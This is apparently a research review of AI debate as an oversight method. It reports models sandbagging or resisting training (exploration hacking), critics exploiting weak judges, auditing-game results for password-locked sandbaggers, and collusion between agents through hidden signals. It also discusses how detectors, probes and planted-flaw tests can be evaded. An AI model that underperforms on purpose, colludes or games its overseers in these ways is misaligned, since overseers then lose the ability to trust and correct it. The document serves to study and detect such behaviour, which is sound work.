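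Underperformance that survives training is weak evidence that a model has a successful strategy for underperforming. These debaters were bad at sandbagging, the judges noticed, and training penalised them, but their health answers still improved slowly. An overseer needs to know why underperformance persists because different causes need different remedies. More health questions solved the problem here, but would do little against a debater that sandbagged without making mistakes.

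The overseer would also have to know which questions to add. Brown and colleagues knew only because they had chosen the topic, so they do not consider changing the mixture a realistic remedy. A developer who looks only at average accuracy might not notice a problem. If accuracy were 80% on other subjects and 40% on health, for example, and health made up 14% of the questions, the average would still be about 74%.

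### Five stages in removing a behaviour

The search for the cause led the researchers to a more general account of how training removes unwanted behaviour. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, describe five stages, each of which depends on the one before. If any stage fails, the behaviour can survive, even if the model knows nothing about its training and is not trying to resist it. Consider a critic that keeps quiet about security flaws in software:

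1. Opportunity: training must include debates in which the critic would keep quiet. If every debate is about mathematics, the critic never has a security flaw to report.
2. Failed execution: the critic must sometimes slip. It might mention a flaw and win the debate, or defend the bad code with such a strange excuse that the judge becomes suspicious.
3. Reward change: the slip must affect the reward. If the judge cannot understand the flaw and approves the code anyway, the critic gains nothing by mentioning it.
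4. Policy update: the training algorithm must turn the difference in reward into a change in the model. After a long debate, it might give the credit to the critic's closing remarks instead of the turn that named the flaw.
5. Generalisation: the change must spread to other cases. The critic might learn to report flaws in payment software and still keep quiet about flaws in login systems.

The unreliable judges in the simpler experiment weakened the third stage, because debaters earned almost as much reward for accepting a lie as for exposing it. In the self-play experiment, the problem was generalisation, and Brown and colleagues found it by checking the earlier stages in turn. They knew the debaters had faced health questions, and the transcripts showed them slipping up. To check the rewards, they used an AI system, which was not given the instructions, to label features of many debates.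 Debaters who revealed why they were holding back tended to lose reward. Picking the wrong answer that their instructions favoured was also associated with heavier penalties than picking other wrong answers. Finally, the debaters obeyed the instructions less as training went on, so the model was changing.

A developer could use the same checks, but would find them harder to apply. The researchers took a long time to find the explanation, even though they had designed the bad behaviour and could control how often it arose. They also warn that penalising clumsy sandbagging may teach a model to sandbag more subtly, so a fall in visible sandbagging is not enough to show that the model sandbags less.

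Brown and colleagues conclude, consistent with the payoff example, that whether collusion survives zero-sum self-play depends greatly on whether the debaters ever slip. They make an exception for cases where learning fails to spread as it did here. An exploration guarantee that ruled out only deliberate strategies would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

Deliberate strategies can work outside debate. The model organisms in *Exploration Hacking* resisted training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Brown and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, report that resisting was easier on multiple-choice questions than on programming tasks with several tests per problem. With several tests, a slip is more likely to change the reward. The debate experiments used only multiple-choice questions, so they may make underperformance look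 more durable than it would be under finer scoring.

Other limits could make the results too optimistic. Both models were much weaker than the systems developers hope to oversee through debate, and a more capable model might slip less often. These debaters also held back because researchers had trained or instructed them to, so they may have had no goal of their own to protect. A model with such a goal might take more care to hide it. On the other hand, the researchers tested no realistic countermeasures, and some might work easily. Exam questions also rarely need the long arguments that debate is supposed to break into steps a judge can check.

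### Debate training when nobody asks for sandbagging

Weak judges cause problems even when debaters are not told to hold back. Wells and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train a Qwen model in an earlier version of the same kind of debate, on competition mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Brown and colleagues add that extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy.

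In the longer debates, the critic sometimes began by saying the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic was trying so hard to win that the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. An overseer who read only the opening might wrongly suspect that the critic was not trying, or even that the debaters were colluding.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results, and they think the choice of problems explains part of the difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, while their Gemini model had more room to improve. They used questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

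The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost every time by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Proposers trained against a critic did not show these habits late in training, although they still took shortcuts in their mathematics.

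The critic raised the proposer's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because developers often have no answer key to tell them when to stop training. Carro and colleagues also call debate training promising, but regard preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an unsolved problem.

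The DeepMind experiment, in which training overcame instructions to mislead the judge, appears to conflict with the self-play experiment on health questions. Early in the DeepMind training, the proposer sometimes revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but later it just solved the problems. The results probably differ because of how widely the instructions applied. Kenton and colleagues gave misleading instructions on every problem, so every debate helped to train the behaviour away. Brown and colleagues had debaters hold back on only about one question in seven, and what the model learned from the other six hardly carried over. Rare misbehaviour may therefore be harder to correct than constant misbehaviour.

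The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. The extra turn gave no advantage with the normal judge.

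Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions, criticisms and replies and then favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a reply improved accuracy on programming problems and abstract puzzles, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that replies made verdicts neither better nor worse in debates without training. None of these studies involved a debater that held back on one topic, so they do not contradict the finding that longer debates can prolong sandbagging. But a developer who shortened debates to limit sandbagging might also remove replies that would have helped a weak judge.

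Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This matters for collusion because a critic that stays fixed during training cannot learn to cooperate. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was about as useful as an optimised one, although its main tests used only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they concluded that the two roles must train together. If they are right, developers cannot avoid the risks of joint training by keeping the critic fixed.

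In a post about the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. They write that systems that are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They therefore propose starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and using debate training to keep them that way. The experiments by Brown and colleagues support starting early, since the critic that began by holding back had not caught up with the control when training stopped. But developers who follow this plan need a way to check, before debate training begins, that the model is not already holding back.

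## An audit exercise to find models that underperform on purpose

Researchers at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors can tell when a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team built five models and another had to say which were sandbagging. The auditors classified one model correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. The models answered test questions rather than debating, but an overseer checking a debater would start with the same kinds of test.

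### The teams and the models

A red team of three or four people built the models and chose the tasks. A blue team of similar size audited the models without knowing how the red team had trained them. The rules barred the auditors from comparing the five models with one another, since a real auditor might have only one model to examine. They could compare each model with a small Llama model they knew to be honest.

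Two of the five models were sandbaggers, both made from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The red team trained them to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless a hidden password appeared in the prompt. To prove that the ability was still there, the red team had to show that the password raised each sandbagger's score on at least one task by ten percentage points or more. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Oak's "password" was a small change in the indentation of the text describing its tools.

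The other three models were honest decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the auditors' own reference model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. Without decoys, an auditor could catch every sandbagger by suspecting every model. To win, the auditors had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50%.

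In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
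| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but accused all three honest models. They missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrote that it was the only model they were confident a developer should deploy. In phase two, they caught Cedar but cleared Oak, and they accused two of the three honest models. They judged one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

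The auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required probabilities of 90% or more to win. The exercise also involved only one team and a handful of models, too few to estimate how often any method would fail in general.

### How each kind of test did

Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in an easier practice game, where the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. Those sandbaggers had learned from examples written by a model told to underperform, and one of them sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar had learned from a model that really was weak, so its mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it counted the trombones as one instrument, as the weak model did.

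The honest models looked as if they were underperforming on purpose. An AI system that helped to read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was "almost exactly 50%". Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, which seemed odd for a model of its apparent size.

The auditors also tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only sandbaggers would suddenly improve. Honest models improved too, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Prompting did help with Oak, raising its score on the hacking puzzles by eight points.

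Probes gave the best evidence in phase one. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, in this case deception, from the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The auditors trained their probes on true and false statements that each model read after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks. But double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had planned, and the auditors did not trust the method enough to rely on it. Later analysis found that the probes could not have caught Oak.

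In phase two, the auditors trained the suspect repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model and measured how much its score rose on that task. This restored all of Cedar's hidden ability. When the researchers later trained Oak this way on the hacking puzzles, its score on them rose by about 35 points. But during the game, the auditors ran out of time to train any model on those puzzles. They trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles and wrongly cleared it. Similarly, the debaters that held back on health questions hardly improved on them when trained on other subjects.

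After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models' weights, because noise can disrupt deliberate underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. The best score under noise averaged 9% above the starting score on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% above it on tasks where they did not. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

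### Why a higher score does not prove that a model was hiding ability

Training on one example was the auditors' best method, but it also improved honest models. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on difficult science questions, so the auditors kept accusing it of underperforming on purpose. The reference model also gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. An example may teach a model something new, or may only clarify what kind of answer the test requires. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the example, and most models rose to nearly 100%.

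Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from training does not measure how much the sandbagging lowered its score. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, while one training example raised it by about 35, so roughly 22 of those 35 points came from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

An auditor would need to know how much an honest model of the same ability would have improved in order to interpret a gain. The reference model was meant to show this, but honest models responded differently from one another. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't establish that it was there. If the model was honest, the training does little harm because it simply improves the model. They still want better detection, since a developer who finds that a model was deliberately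 hiding its abilities has reason to worry about what else it might do. They also caution that a model with its own reasons to underperform may be harder to restore than one with a password.

Statistical tests have done better in an easier setting. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses methods from exam design to estimate a model's ability and the difficulty of each question. One test looks for unusual patterns, such as failing easy questions while answering hard ones. The other compares the model's estimated ability with its past results. Together they flagged 94–97% of runs in which a model was told to sandbag. The pattern test alone caught only 35% of runs where the model underperformed evenly on everything, and the other test requires past results that the auditor can trust.

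The researchers set the pattern test to flag 10% of honest runs. If sandbagging is rare, a test with that false positive rate can flag more honest models than sandbaggers. Suppose that 5 models in 100 sandbag, and that a test catches 95% of sandbaggers and flags 10% of honest models. It would flag about five sandbaggers and nine or ten honest models.

### Below-chance testing

Forensic psychologists have a way to catch people who fake memory loss or poor eyesight. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which every question has two options, one of them correct. People who don't know the answers will guess and get about half right, while people who know the answers and avoid them will get fewer than half right. A score far below half requires knowing the answers.

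Suppose that a test has n questions with a options each, so that a guess is correct with probability p = 1/a. The probability of exactly k correct guesses, which Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply to hearing tests, is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

With 100 two-choice questions, guessing gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. About 18% of guessers would score 45 or lower, so a score in that range is unremarkable. A score of 35 is three standard deviations below the average. Adding up P(k) for every score from 0 to 35 gives the chance that a guesser scores 35 or lower, which is about 0.18%, or one in 570.

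The score also gives a rough idea of how much the person knows. Someone who deliberately gets K answers wrong and guesses the rest scores (100 − K)/2 on average. A score of 35 therefore suggests that the person knew and avoided about 30 answers (K = 30).

Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, applied the same reasoning to a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. When asked which of two sets of coins was worth more, the suspect chose wrongly more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing at random would be wrong ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

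A very low score can have other causes. Steffens and colleagues mention faulty equipment and systematic errors by the examiner or listener. In an AI test, swapped labels in the answer key would have the same effect.

The bigger weakness is that a faker can aim for a score of 50. In laboratory studies, these tests have caught between 40% and 60% of fakers while clearing about 95% of honest people. Orthey and colleagues report that almost half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers. They asked 73 people who did this to feign red-green colour blindness, and the total scores on the standard version of the test looked just like guessing. The fakers switched between right and wrong answers more often than real guessers would, so the researchers could tell them apart to some extent by counting the switches. A model like Cedar would not need to look random, because it could copy the scores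 of a weaker model that gets many questions right.

### Small models that chose a letter instead

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried below-chance testing on three small language models (8 billion parameters or fewer). Each model was told to underperform deliberately and answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

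Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by answering E 32% of the time and F 26% of the time, largely regardless of what those options said. Cacioli then told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct. The two that had mostly ignored the first instruction now scored below chance in most subjects, with accuracy as low as 2.4%, which shows they were able to avoid correct answers even though the instruction to underperform had not made them do so.

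In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to check whether the preference for E came from how the questions were written. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of questions when the correct answer was at E and on 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. But it chose the same letter before and after rotation on only 37% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed preference for a position.

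A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), told two Llama models to work out the correct answer and then avoid it. One model chose option I in 99.9% of its answers, and the other model did so in 87.4%. Both chose I every time when they received no question, so they may simply have failed to follow a two-step instruction.

A below-chance test would miss a model that keeps choosing one letter, but an auditor could easily notice the pattern. However, the evidence for this warning sign comes from a few small models that were explicitly told to underperform, and Cacioli does not know how often honest models would also favour one letter under other unusual prompts. A more capable model could avoid correct answers without favouring any position. Below-chance testing might then work better, unless the model also kept its score above chance.

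### Monitoring, noise and fine-tuning against exploration hacking

*Exploration Hacking* reports much better results with some of the same methods on its own training-resistant models. One of these models normally wrote good code but added subtle bugs whenever a task imported a software library that UK AISI makes for safety tests. Its code passed about 65% of test cases without the library and about 20% with it.

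A separate AI model read this model's code and short explanations and scored how suspicious they looked. It reliably told the sandbagging model apart from smaller, honest models that did about as badly, even when it had little guidance on what to look for. Adding noise to the model's weights also exposed the sandbagging. As the noise increased, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell steadily, but accuracy on tasks with the library rose for a while before it collapsed.

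Fine-tuning on good solutions removed the behaviour. This training does not rely on the model finding the right action on its own, so the model cannot block it by avoiding exploration. Although the solutions came from a model less than a third of the sandbagger's size, about 100 training steps brought the sandbagger's score back to its normal level, which reinforcement learning had failed to do.

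*Exploration Hacking* calls these results "encouraging but expected". Its sandbaggers were easy to monitor because they reasoned openly about underperforming, and they had learned the behaviour through narrow training that noise can disturb. Cedar did not reason about sandbagging. Its auditors also had to deal with decoys that the red team had designed to look suspicious, while the monitor in *Exploration Hacking* only had to separate sandbaggers from ordinary weak models.

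*Exploration Hacking* also tested 12 leading models of the time, without training them to underperform. The models could read files about their own training while they answered virology questions. An AI judge classified 23% of the runs as exploration hacking when the files gave the most detail and 18% when they gave the least. Many models reasoned about their training but did not act on that reasoning, and the researchers think that such occasional underperformance would not be enough to resist training.

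*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) adds that a detector that works against a fixed model may not catch a model adapted to evade it.

### Debaters without an answer key

Most of these tests need an answer key, which developers don't have for the questions debate is meant to settle. Tests that look for below-chance scores also can't be applied to a critic that stays silent, because silence has no chance level to compare against.

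Deception probes would also be harder to interpret. A debater told to defend a wrong answer has to say false things, so it might set off a probe while doing its best. A critic can underperform by ignoring a flaw, without saying anything false. The red team in the auditing game included hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe partly because a model can fail at them without making a false statement.

Further training needs examples of good criticism. People or a trusted model could write some, but training on them does not guarantee that the critic will use its full ability. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* illustrates this with chess. If a model trains on the moves of grandmasters and still plays worse than they do, it probably could not play at their level before, but if it reaches their level, it might still be hiding greater skill. A critic trained on human criticism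 could likewise learn to report every flaw that people find and leave out others it detects.

### Planting flaws for the critic to find

An overseer can plant a mistake in a debate to see whether a debater objects, which a court cannot do to test a defence lawyer during a trial. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies this idea when he suggests training critics on planted or already known flaws, both in the work under debate and in the other debater's argument. Since people know where these flaws are, they can check whether the critic points them out.

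The same flaws can serve as a test, provided that the overseer keeps some out of training. The measure is

missed-flaw rate = planted flaws that the critic did not report / all planted flaws.

For example, a critic that identifies 170 of 200 planted flaws has missed 15%. With 200 flaws, that estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Someone has to check that the critic named the actual flaw each time. The overseer should also include some arguments without planted flaws, because otherwise a critic that objected to everything could get a perfect score.

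As with the health questions, an average can hide a critic's silence on one subject. Suppose that 20 of the 200 planted flaws involve faked data, and the critic misses 15 of those but only 9 of the other 180. Its overall miss rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%, which may not look alarming, but it misses 75% of the flaws involving faked data and 5% of the rest. The overseer therefore needs to plant enough flaws in each subject to calculate separate miss rates.

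A high rate could still mean that the critic cannot find the flaws. The comparison with a trusted model that Buhl and colleagues suggested would help test this. The overseer could also give the critic pairs of arguments that are identical except for one planted flaw, and ask which argument is sound. Guessing would get about 50 out of 100 right, so a score of 35 would be strong evidence that the critic can see the flaws and is avoiding the right answers.

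Greenblatt also suggests changing details that should not affect performance, such as describing the same research as work on safety or as work on making AI more capable. An overseer could adapt this to look for collusion. The critic would read arguments with planted flaws, half labelled at random as written by a copy of itself and the rest as written by an unrelated system. If it missed 30% of the flaws in arguments attributed to its copy and 5% in the others, inability would not explain the gap, because random labelling would make the flaws equally hard on average. The critic might be protecting its copy, but it might also trust its copy's work too much.

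### Debaters that recognise planted flaws

All of these checks assume that the critic treats planted flaws like any others. Suppose that it recognises a share r of them as planted and reports every one of those, but hides a share h of all other flaws. Ignoring the flaws that it cannot find, its missed-flaw rate on the test would be

(1 − r) × h.

If r is 90% and h is 60%, the test measures a rate of 6%, although the critic hides 60% of the flaws in real debates.

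People who fake impairments can do something similar. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that tests for faking often use easy tasks that look hard. A person who notices how easy the task is may realise its purpose and perform normally. Lawyers sometimes tell clients about these tests in advance, and people can also read about them online.

A debater might recognise a planted flaw because the mistake is too simple, or because the surrounding text does not read like another AI's work. Redwood Research suggests that a model could also learn the difference during training, and continue to sandbag on everything except the kinds of flaw that people plant. Real mistakes that researchers made and later discovered would look more natural, but a model may have read the published corrections. An overseer could check how recognisable the planted flaws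 are by asking a trusted model to sort them from natural ones. If the trusted model can, the debater probably can too, but if it fails, a more capable debater might still succeed.

People also cannot plant flaws that no person could find, although developers need AI critics most for those flaws. Greenblatt hopes that a critic's mistakes would help with this problem. A critic might hide a flaw that a person planted, mistaking it for one that no person could find. Training the critic to report that flaw could make it hide fewer flaws in general, including some that people cannot find. It would then win more debates by reporting them, and training would reinforce the change.

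The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to stop sandbagging on one kind of task also stops it on others. In Redwood Research's earlier experiments on password-locked models, training on good examples usually did carry over. Reinforcement learning also worked, but too slowly to suggest that one slip quickly leads to many more. Oak, however, kept sandbagging on hacking puzzles after training on other tasks. A developer who relied on planted flaws would therefore need to plant some in every subject where a hidden flaw could do serious harm.

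## Drexler's proposal for preventing collusion between AI systems

The tests in the audit exercise examine one model at a time. Developers could also arrange a group of AI systems so that collusion between them is unlikely to work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued for this in 2022. Many AI safety researchers had dismissed plans to have very capable systems check each other because they assumed such systems would inevitably collude. Drexler replied that he had never seen an explicit argument for this assumption. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his reasons for disagreeing, which he had set out in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

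### Six conditions for collusion

Drexler lists six conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to collude. The table shows how they apply to a debate between copies of one model.

| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Debate in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Easier: there are two |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Harder: either debater can expose the other |
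| Similarity | They share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals | Easier: they differ only in their roles |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes through few channels | Mixed: each reads the other's statements, but so does the judge |
| Repetition | They act repeatedly and see each other's actions | They act once and see little | Easier if the debate has several turns |
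| Shared knowledge | They all understand the situation | They do not | Easier: one model learned both roles |

Drexler's argument depends mostly on the second condition. Suppose a flawed answer passes only if ten critics all stay silent, and each critic independently has a 20% chance of speaking up. All ten stay silent only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). As with the repeated debates in the safety case, this advantage disappears if the critics are copies that always make the same choice.

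Drexler also argues that developers would create the conditions that make collusion harder anyway, because they are good engineering. Several different systems would propose answers and others would criticise them. Each would receive only the information its task required. The developers would use fixed models that start every problem afresh, so a debater could not return a favour from an earlier debate.

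One reader objected that larger groups are sometimes better at conspiring. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. A coup can succeed with part of the inner circle, while hiding a flaw requires the silence of everyone who notices it. Adding critics therefore helps only if the judge takes a single objection seriously. If the judge follows the majority, a colluding majority is enough to make the judge overlook the flaw.

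### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected this kind of plan earlier the same year in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argues that people could not join the arrangement because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

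In his example, two AI systems have unrelated goals that they hide from their developers. One designs tiny machines for the developers and aims to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs and aims to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the checker can verify from the designer's code that the commitment is real, approving such a design serves both systems' goals. They don't need to exchange messages, trust each other or have a shared past, and the designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal.

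The deal requires the checker to predict reliably what the designer will do, which Yudkowsky says is beyond human-level intelligence. It also requires an outcome that both prefer. In a later exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that if two AI systems had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason not to collude. But he thought developers had nowhere near enough control over a network's goals to arrange this. A zero-sum reward makes the debaters' rewards opposite, but not their goals.

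Drexler answered that Yudkowsky was making a claim about all possible arrangements of AI systems. Drexler could refute it by finding some arrangements in which collusion failed, even if it succeeded in others. Yudkowsky replied that a formal proof was unlikely in either direction. He could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to prevent stronger ones from causing a catastrophe. Drexler thought such systems could do a great deal, including engineering design and searching for weaknesses in defences.

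They therefore disagreed less about present-day systems than their conclusions suggest. They disagreed mainly about whether systems too weak to coordinate through each other's code would be strong enough to be useful. For AI debate, the answer may be yes for a while, since the UK AI Security Institute's safety case concerns an agent only somewhat better than people at research. Another forum commenter accepted Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but sided with Yudkowsky on debate. This commenter expected that two players under few constraints would become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence.

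Yudkowsky also worried that AI systems that watch each other for deception have to think about minds and deception. He would rather build a single system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. Debate training rules out that precaution because a debater has to anticipate its opponent and persuade a judge.

Some writers doubt that diversity would last. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that there is one best action for any situation and goal, so systems that get better at finding it will come to think alike. Thinking alike might help them predict each other, but it does not give them the same goals. Two excellent chess programs may evaluate a position in nearly the same way and still play to beat each other.

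### Copies that need no messages

Copies of one model may be able to predict each other long before they reach superintelligence, without analysing any code. The prediction is imperfect, because the proposer and critic have different prompts and see different things. How good it must be depends on what the debaters want. Let s be the chance that one debater makes the same choice as the other. In the earlier payoff example, where each debater puts a value v on every hidden flaw, a debater that takes its own choice as evidence of the other's prefers silence when

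v > 2(1 − s)/s.

If s is 0.5, a debater can't infer anything about the other's choice from its own, and it prefers silence only if v is above 2. If s is 0.9, v only has to be above about 0.22. Using different models would lower s and so raise the v needed for collusion, but even if s were 0.6, a debater would prefer silence if v were above about 1.33.

Drexler agreed that copies need special care. He suggested treating several copies as a single source of information, so that their agreement counts as only one opinion. Developers could restart a copy from a saved state, vary the circumstances and see whether its answer changes. They could also limit communication, which would stop copies from coordinating on anything that requires new information.

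However, limiting communication does little to prevent mutual silence, because two copies that both tend to ignore a certain kind of flaw don't need to communicate to stay silent about it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This example shows only that coordination can arise without instructions, since raising prices together was profitable, whereas a debater loses reward by staying silent. Brown and colleagues' self-play debaters showed no sign of colluding.

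### How often different models make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to have two different models debate, but they would be less evenly matched than two copies of the same model. They may also overlook the same flaws, in which case the judge gains less from having both.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, measured this overlap on three tasks in which language models had to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. An ideal pair, right whenever at least one of its two models was right, would have removed between 18% and 77% of the errors that the better model made alone, depending on the models and the task. Pairs from different companies tended to do best.

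The partner repeated between 23% and 82% of the better model's errors. If their errors were independent, a partner that was right 80% of the time would correct about 80% of them. So if the partner corrects only 18%, the two models share most of their blind spots, unless the partner is very poor at the task. These figures come from older models such as GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models' errors could overlap more or less.

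These are honest mistakes, but a developer who wants several critics to prevent collusion must account for them. If ten critics share a blind spot, the developer has fewer than ten independent chances that one will report a flaw. The developer can measure the overlap by planting flaws and counting how often critics miss the same ones, but this will not reveal whether the critics would agree to hide a flaw they had all found.

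### Debaters that repeat each other

Debaters can also stop opposing each other because the designers asked them to agree. Chen and colleagues compared a competitive debate, in which each model had to convince a judge of its own position, with one in which the models tried to reach a consensus. Models seeking consensus often repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the answer independently. A strong model would also give up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one.

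The researchers scored performance out of 100, penalising missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and a small Mistral model scored 55.0. Together they scored 75.0 in the consensus debate, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. When GPT-4o-mini worked with Llama 3.1, which was about as good, the pair scored 85.0, higher than either model alone.

The debaters in these debates hid nothing and followed their instructions, but the judge still did not get to see the disagreements that would have been most useful. An overseer can catch this kind of failure by comparing the wording of the two sides, but cannot catch a shared omission that way.

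The competitive debates did much worse. GPT-4o-mini and the Mistral model scored 34.0 because debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone does not guarantee improvement, since debaters can settle into an equilibrium in which their statements give the judge no information. They accept that competitive debate has worked in other settings. Their debaters also followed prompts and lacked the training that made debate useful in the DeepMind experiment.

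Under their own proposal, debaters are instructed to add missing evidence and concede correct points, and a program checks that their quotations are exact. This version outscored the competitive one by 12 to 37 points across repeated runs with four pairs of models. But it relies on debaters trying to help the judge. It also skips the debate whenever the two models give the same answer at the start, so a pair that colluded to give the same wrong answer would avoid scrutiny.

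### Detecting collusion from messages and internal activity

If developers cannot prevent collusion, they might still detect it. Rose and colleagues trained probes, like those in the auditing game, on the internal activity of language models in simulated committees where some members had instructions to collude. They combined the probes' scores for each member to judge whether a group was colluding, then tested the method on tasks not used in training.

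In one of these tasks, agents playing blackjack shared information through hidden signals in their public messages. AI judges that read the transcripts could not tell colluding players from honest ones unless they first saw examples of such signalling. With only examples from the committees, a Claude model caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. The best probe method for each of the four models tested reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

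The probes' success carried over only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. Rose and colleagues tested them in environments built by other researchers. In one, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so reading the transcripts would have been almost useless for detecting it.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer a likely reason. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, without detecting any decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused.

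The experiment consisted of 2,500 committee discussions, each with three to eight agents, all run on the same Qwen model. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and one the colluders wanted. The table shows how well several probes distinguished the colluders from the other agents.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Earlier type of probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
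| Probe trained with refusers as examples, colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
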